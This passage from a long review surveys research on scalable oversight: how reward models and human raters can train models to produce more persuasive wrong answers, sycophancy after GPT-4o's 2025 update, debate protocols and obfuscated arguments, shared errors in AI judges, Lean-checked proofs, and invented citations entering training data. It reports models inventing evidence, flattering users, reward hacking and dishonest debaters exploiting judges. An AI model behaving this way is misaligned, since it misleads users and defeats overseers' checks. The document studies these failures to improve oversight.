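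Wrong answers become more polished in all three cases, even when the model becomes more accurate. Training could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while raising evaluators' false positive rate. Users would encounter fewer wrong answers but find each one harder to recognise.

The example also assumes very poor judges. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, lay participants were more confident in the right one of two answers about 60% of the time. If raters picked the right one of two equally polished answers that often, correctness would be worth about 0.4 points. The share of right answers in the top row would then rise to 62% instead of falling.

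Stronger training doesn't always make matters worse. In the top row, the highest-scoring answers are both polished and right, so they eventually become more common as training gets stronger. The share of right answers rises back above 50% at a λ of about 4 and reaches 64% at 10. If the highest-scoring answers were wrong, stronger training would make wrong answers increasingly common.

Shapira and colleagues derive a closely related result for sycophancy. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The total change in the share of endorsements is

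E_λ[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(λr)) / Z

where the subscript 0 refers to the model before training. For weak training, endorsements become more common if they score higher on average than corrections, which is the same condition as the one for correctness. For strong training, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can reverse the result. The change also depends on how varied the model's responses are. A model that almost always corrects a particular mistake has few endorsements for training to promote.

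Even when most raters favour agreement, the reward may not, because strong objections to a few bad answers can outweigh a mild preference for many others. Suppose raters compare answers that endorse a mistake with answers that correct it. They prefer the endorsement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth because the mistake is dangerous. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices averages the log odds of preferring the endorsement, which comes to about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections.

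Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction with best-of-N selection. As the reward model had more responses to pick from, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured endorsements and decreased on prompts where it favoured corrections. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The experiment supports the claim that training exploits a reward's biases, and shows that training can also make a model more truthful when the reward favours truth.

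### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested the whole argument with people. They trained small language models of about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

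The researchers used two reward models for the questions. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and the "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule to imitate the brief testing that student evaluators did in a pilot study.

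The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and ten students with experience in Python. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

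| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong outputs on the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, discrimination J was about −0.17.

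The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the extra errors didn't come from carelessness. The increase was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the training, depending on the task and reward.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the inventions were more convincing after training. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model argued for only one. Programs written after training were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first. But on the full set of tests, the trained model's program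 passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their false positive rate rose far less. This suggests that flaws in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the misleading behaviour.

### The dispute over the experiment

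In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. They reproduced the question-answering result with the general reward model, but their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, although the passages averaged about 5,000.

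When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, so they had no way to check the answer. As a result, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

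Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also went back to the shortened passages while keeping the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the exploitation of the reward entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the newer model or the reasoning was enough to stop the fall in accuracy. The full passages explain most of the later improvement. The test also counted exploitation only when the reward rose while accuracy fell, so it would miss a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same.

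In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, its experiment with the task-specific reward model or its training on programs. They had limited computing power, and each run with full passages needed eight specialised processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was not given the passages either.

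Without the human evaluation, we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers were more convincing than before. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule this out, as the worked example showed. The critique undermines the claim that training failed to make the model more correct, but it doesn't directly test the rise in the false positive rate.

The programming result is less vulnerable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, though Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. But the experiment used an automatic test as its reward, so it provides little evidence about what a reward model learns from human opinion.

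In a reply that appears in the online forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never told the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long articles. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may have the same problem.

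People do judge summaries of documents they haven't read, so the point about hurried raters has some merit. But the evaluators in this experiment could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent. The reply also gives no good reason to withhold most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question. The original paper didn't explain either choice. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model and the language model, so readers could hardly have noticed that those inputs differed.

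The study remains good evidence that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are right. It is weak evidence of how much this happens in ordinary training at a large AI company, where both the model and the raters usually have the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this incentive has already affected commercial products trained on user feedback.

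### What happened when OpenAI trained on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Within three days OpenAI began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

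OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

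OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such problems as grounds for delaying a release, even when users' ratings are good.

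In this case, a real product became more agreeable after its developer gave more weight to approval, and the problem didn't show in the approval figures. But OpenAI changed several things at the same time, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and described its account as an early assessment. It also didn't publish figures on whether the model made more factual mistakes. The update is therefore stronger evidence that training can reward pleasing people than that such training makes wrong answers more common.

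Feedback from users may be riskier than feedback from paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception will probably like an answer that shares it, while an independent rater might know better. They didn't test this, but users who click the thumbs-up button are judging responses to their own prompts.

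### Why a guess can beat "I don't know"

Models can also learn to give plausible wrong answers without being influenced by human taste. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, admitting uncertainty is never the best response. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its marking instructions such an answer could still rank below one that contained invented details.

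Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering and should say that it doesn't know. First Proof's negative marks for errors work on the same principle.

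Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss the tests that companies use to compare models, so their argument affects training only if developers adjust their models to do well on those tests. The same reasoning applies directly when the training reward comes from a right-or-wrong check. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes experiments that gave models some credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

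Human raters could undo some of this improvement if they penalise refusals more than factual errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did. Combining a reward for admitting uncertainty with one based on such ratings would give the model conflicting incentives.

### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

With a verifiable reward, a model gains nothing from polish, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of how confidently the model describes it. Wrong outputs can still pass if the test is too weak, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where the reward was an automatic check based on the two easiest tests. Passing those tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. Because the check had much the same weakness as the students it imitated, the model learned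 to write wrong programs that passed the check and also convinced the students.

When the researchers instead required programs to pass every test for a problem, correctness improved, and the students' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was right. Developers can add tests when they discover wrong programs that pass, but a bias that most raters share is much harder to remove. Shapira and colleagues similarly attribute a bias in a verifiable reward to a mistake in how the developer specified the check, and a bias in a reward model to the people who supplied the ratings.

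Checking whether an answer is right doesn't test the reasons given for it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their question-answering model only for choosing the right option, it chose correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. ChatGPT's equilibrium proof would also have passed a check of its final answer, because its conclusion was true even though its argument was faulty. Lean avoids this problem for formal proofs, but most explanations people read are in ordinary language, which Lean can't check.

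Many tasks have no complete automatic check. Developers cannot write a test suite to determine whether a summary leaves out the most important point, whether a referee report has found a paper's main weakness or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. They can verify some details, such as whether the cited sources exist, but for the rest they still need human raters, AI judges or a method such as debate. People also find mistakes hard to recognise in some of these tasks, because what makes a correct result hard to specify for a computer can also make it hard for a rater to check.

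## Can people be helped to judge work beyond their ability?

A person who can't judge a long piece of work may still be able to judge a small part of it. Most proposals for scalable oversight rely on this. If AI systems can find the part that the whole depends on, a person only has to check that part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by going through its steps. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation is for a different version. A person can quickly check which version the program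 uses without reading the whole program.

This works because the dispute ends on a fact that the person can look up. If it ended on whether one paragraph of a proof was sound, the person might judge the paragraph by how sound it looked. Someone who is right about such paragraphs 60% of the time will be right about the whole proof only 60% of the time, however skilfully the AI systems narrowed the dispute.

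Even 60% may be too optimistic, because a dishonest AI system can choose where the dispute ends. Suppose a correct argument contains 100 claims, and a person would rightly accept 95 of them but reject the other five because they look implausible. If that person checked one claim at random, they would reach the right verdict 95% of the time, but a dishonest critic who knew which five looked implausible could win every time by disputing one of them.

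### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, it goes as follows:

1. Debater A answers a question and divides the case for the answer into smaller claims.
2. Debater B picks one of the claims and says that it is false.
3. A divides that claim into smaller ones, and B picks again.
4. When a claim is small enough, a person decides whether it is true. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

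If A's answer is wrong, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false. B picks that claim, and A can only defend it with further claims, at least one of which is also false. Eventually the person has to judge a false claim. If A's answer is right and A argues honestly, B has no false claim to pick. Lying should therefore be harder than exposing a lie, because the opponent needs to find only one false claim among all those the liar has to defend. The process is also quick. If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds are enough to reduce a million steps to one.

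All this assumes that B can find the false claim. In 2020 a researcher named Barnes described debates in which B can't, a problem now called "obfuscated arguments". The standard example uses the product of two very large primes. A claims that this number is itself prime, and B can run a fast test that shows it isn't. A then divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. One of these ten claims is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the divisors of such a number, so B has to guess which one. If each round splits the chosen range into ten again, B has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row.

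The person can't solve the problem by ruling against A whenever B insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about a correct argument.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater, Alice, divides her answer into claims. The second, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. She then divides that claim further, and Bob gives new probabilities. In the last round a person judges a single claim, and Alice receives

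s × (h − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the claim, h is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not, and s is 1 if Alice said that p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds use the same formula with smaller stakes and compare Bob's probability with his own later estimates. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's overall estimate supports her answer.

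In the prime number example, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one. He can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and say that all ten are certainly not true together. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. If she picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and she misses the reward at the start because Bob has rejected her answer as a whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always limit a dishonest Alice to roughly this result without much more computing power than she has. The computing power he needs rises about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the number of claims has to stay small.

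An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every claim her argument uses. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the majority would still favour it if a tenth of all the studies turned out to be worthless. In this example, ρ is 4.

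Mathematical proofs are less stable, because one wrong step can ruin them. If a proof depends on ten claims, ρ can be as high as 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of five, that is about 1 in 4,000 for the drug argument and 1 in a million for the proof. Bob can defeat even a correct argument if it isn't stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one.

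The theorem also treats the person's verdict on the last claim as the truth. If the person accepts false claims that look right, Alice earns her reward by predicting what the person will believe. Changing the earlier rounds can't correct this, so the theory doesn't establish how well people judge the claims debaters bring to them.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

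### How people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

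Each participant chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the participant could ask it questions. The table gives the results for people and for AI judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

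| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
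| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate raised human accuracy by a statistically significant 16 percentage points, while consultancy made no significant difference. But people who had read a debate still chose the true statement only 57.6% of the time, when guessing between the two answers would give 50%. They accepted the false statement the other 42.4% of the time, so their discrimination J was 0.15. Lay people who read ordinary AI explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study had a J of about 0.2, although the questions were different.

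The groups were also small. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, which gives the second percentage a margin of error of about ten points. This experiment alone doesn't show that people do better than chance after a debate. The evidence is better when combined with the experiment in which people read a debate and then discussed it in groups, where accuracy was 61.3% after reading and before discussion.

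The comparison with consultancy is uncertain too. Participants in the debate experiment started with accuracy well below 50%, so they had more false beliefs to correct than those in the consultancy experiment. Afterwards the two groups' accuracy differed by nine percentage points, which could be chance with so few people. In another experiment, participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

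Voting produced the highest human accuracy. Carro and colleagues counted answers that people had given individually as the votes of small groups. When they gave more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right more often, 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample, so a company that kept only their judgments would lose most of its data.

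The debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned, and nobody had trained them to win. A dishonest AI system might look for claims that people tend to misjudge, but these debaters didn't. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average debates, not the worst case.

The AI judges gained less from debate than people did, but most of them were far more accurate both before and after it. They probably gained less because they already knew many of the facts. The smallest model in the table, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% accuracy to slightly below chance after debate. When the researchers told AI judges to start from a true or false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4's.

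### Debate as a source of rewards

In many earlier experiments, debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate often helped, partly because the debaters quoted the passage. The benefit was smaller or absent when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the strong model had defended without a critic.

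Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. This is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

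In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked answers for itself much less often when it had a critic's opinion to read. Earlier studies found that AI critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and programs, but that critics also report flaws that don't exist, so a judge that accepts a critique without checking it is still relying on an unchecked opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing, before using debate, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

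In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI models that have given different answers try to resolve their disagreement instead of arguing for fixed positions. They look for the claim on which they really differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. On difficult exam questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

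The researchers' own analysis shows where the gain comes from. A judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both models agree, so its accuracy is roughly

P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the models disagree. Suppose q is 50%, so the judge is guessing. In ordinary debate the models never agree, and the judge is right half the time. If discussion leaves both models right in 50% of cases, both wrong in 20% and still divided in 30%, the judge is right 65% of the time without having become any better at judging.

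This method therefore depends on the models being honest and having different weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues assume honesty. They selected questions on which the models had disagreed and at least one was right, so the test excluded questions on which both models made the same mistake from the start.

None of these experiments trained the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained them on competition mathematics, using Google's Gemini models. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts were the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rated the solution lower.

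Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although the reward kept rising. The judge had become worse at recognising wrong solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an automatic check of the answer reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

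Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to prevent this. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth about a solution, whether it was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when it only had to classify them, so knowing whether a solution was right was evidently not enough to persuade this judge.

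Elasky, Jiang and Kenton's experiments all used AI judges on questions with known answers. Researchers needed the answers to measure accuracy, but debate would be most useful for work with no answer key. It is also unknown whether a human judge would stay reliable against debaters that had trained for thousands of rounds to win.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

AI judges are cheap and have more knowledge of many subjects than the people companies can afford to hire. One could let them judge the work instead of helping people to do it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Five models from different companies and three people marked the answers. The models mostly ranked the answers as the people did, with correlations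 between 0.72 and 0.85.

All five models nevertheless gave full marks to 13 answers that had received zero from the human markers. These were short numerical answers with suitable units and believable values. When the researchers gave the models the correct solution, the number fell to two. But the models also relied on solutions that the researchers had deliberately falsified. In five cases every model gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks, because the answer didn't match the false solution.

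Thirteen answers are only about 1% of the total, and some may not be clear mistakes. For example, one question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave the force of the water alone, about 4.2 million newtons, while the official solution of 28 million includes the air pressing down on the water. For essays, the models' rankings had almost nothing in common with the human markers' rankings, but the markers hardly agreed with each other either, so there was no dependable standard for judging the AI.

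The 13 answers still show a weakness that can't be seen in average accuracy. A panel of these five models would have approved all 13, and a sixth model might have too. To show why this matters, the table compares four judges, assuming an AI system that gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Judge | Mistakes per 100 answers | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Discrimination (J) |
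|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally often on right and wrong answers | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.90 |
| The same, but less accurate | 15 | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.70 |
| Errs only where the AI system errs | 5 | 5 | 5.3% | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |

The first and third judges are both 95% accurate, but the third lets through ten times as many wrong answers. The second judge makes three times as many mistakes as the third, yet still lets through fewer wrong answers. The last judge is 90% accurate but useless, and a judge like this will appear more accurate as the AI system improves.

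Shared mistakes are also more harmful in training, because a judge that shares a misconception rewards wrong answers based on it every time. As with peer reviewers, a second judge helps only if it tends to make different mistakes.

The most obvious way to get shared mistakes is to let a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten leading models to produce something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Some models agreed with themselves much more often than others. In a separate test on medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. A model's approval of its own answer can therefore be weak evidence that the answer is right, though a correlation across ten models doesn't show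 that consistency causes mistakes.

Using several copies of one model doesn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some of the copies to start from a false belief. After the debate, the copies discussed their verdicts. A copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected itself 17.7% of the time. In panels made up of different models, a lone correct model gave up its answer 18.7% of the time and a lone wrong one corrected itself 25.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the truth. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The mixed panels also had different personas, which may account for some of the benefit.

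### Proofs that a computer can check

The safest check does not depend on how convincing the work looks. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which many results in computer science depended. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each involving three variables, can all be true at once. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

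OpenAI's algorithm needs about

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. The hypothesis is therefore false. Lance Fortnow, one of the blog's two authors, accepted this within days without having verified the proof himself.

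He had good reason to, because OpenAI also published a proof in Lean. Lean checks every step, so it catches the flaw in an obfuscated argument without anyone having to find it, as someone must in a debate.

As with any Lean proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, because a small difference in wording can change what is proved. Proving "there is a fast algorithm that works for every formula" would refute the hypothesis, but "for every formula there is a fast algorithm" is trivially true, because an algorithm for a single formula could just print the stored answer.

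Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after the announcement. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also found that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The Lean verification doesn't reveal this limit, so someone could wrongly conclude from the verified proof that 3-SAT had become easy to solve.

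Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another OpenAI release, for which checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages, and perhaps looking up the definitions they use. Like a proof, a statement can look right and be wrong, but twelve statements are few enough for several specialists to each read them all carefully.

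Even before AI, mathematicians rarely checked everything. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusted the authors and other readers. He also recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult manuscript, then being unable to answer when his adviser asked for the idea behind the proof. Lean can likewise verify every step without explaining the idea, which is one reason researchers wrote simpler proofs of the October result within days.

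Many of the AI-written results that OpenAI released in one day in October had no complete formal proof. Specialists have to read those themselves or wait for someone to formalise them. Formalisation can now be quick. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a result about the equations that describe moving fluids. The published result was narrower than OpenAI's announcement had suggested, so readers had to check the statement of the result, rather than rely on the press call, to learn what the AI had proved.

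## What accepted errors do to the sources future models learn from

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable tool can check a Wikipedia paragraph, a programming answer or most journal articles. When evaluators accept an error in one of these, it stays where AI systems can find it. A later model may learn the error during training or read it while searching the web to answer a question. If people publish that model's output, the error becomes more common in the next model's training data.

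This loop requires a model to write a false statement, a community to accept it, training or search data to include it, and a later model to repeat it. Invented references are the easiest errors to trace through these steps, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

Models readily invent references when people ask for sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that all the invented ones came in response to a request to cite. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request.

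Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to estimate how many were invented. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references were untraceable even before chatbots, because of misprints and obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that papers in the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were invented.

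About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen papers but don't systematically check their references. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with their published journal versions, and found that 85% of the invented references remained. The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal published, so reviewers may have stopped more than 15% of the invented references.

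Published references then enter the databases that people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that Ben Williamson, an education researcher, came across several citations of an article he had never written. Someone who searches for such an article may find an entry for it and conclude that it is real.

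Authors were copying references to nonexistent works long before chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes a made-up paper, in a made-up journal, that was cited almost 400 times. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* makes the same point about a more recent nonexistent paper, with 43 citations, that many readers would assume a chatbot had invented. AI gives authors many more false references to copy.

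Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references because developers train on the open-access papers that contain them. They did not test this. The best evidence that models learn errors from published work comes from a nonsense phrase.

### How "vegetative electron microscopy" reached chatbots

"Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, although scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to produce images of very small things. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The digitising process read straight across the pages' two columns, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right.

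The phrase reappeared decades later in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues then had language models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

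The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had passed reviewers and editors at several journals by November 2022, when a Russian chemist pointed it out on a website for discussing published research (Retraction Watch, 2025). By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. Springer Nature retracted one after an investigation that also raised concerns about its peer review. MDPI, another publisher, changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended a third paper but later issued a correction. The journal's editor-in-chief had accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used it for cellulose made by bacteria.

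In this case, journals accepted an error, it probably entered training data from the web, and several generations of models repeated it. But the error began with a scanner and a translator, so the case lacks the first step of the loop. It is also unclear how many later authors got the phrase from a model. Many of them were Iranian and could have made the same translation error or copied the phrase from one another.

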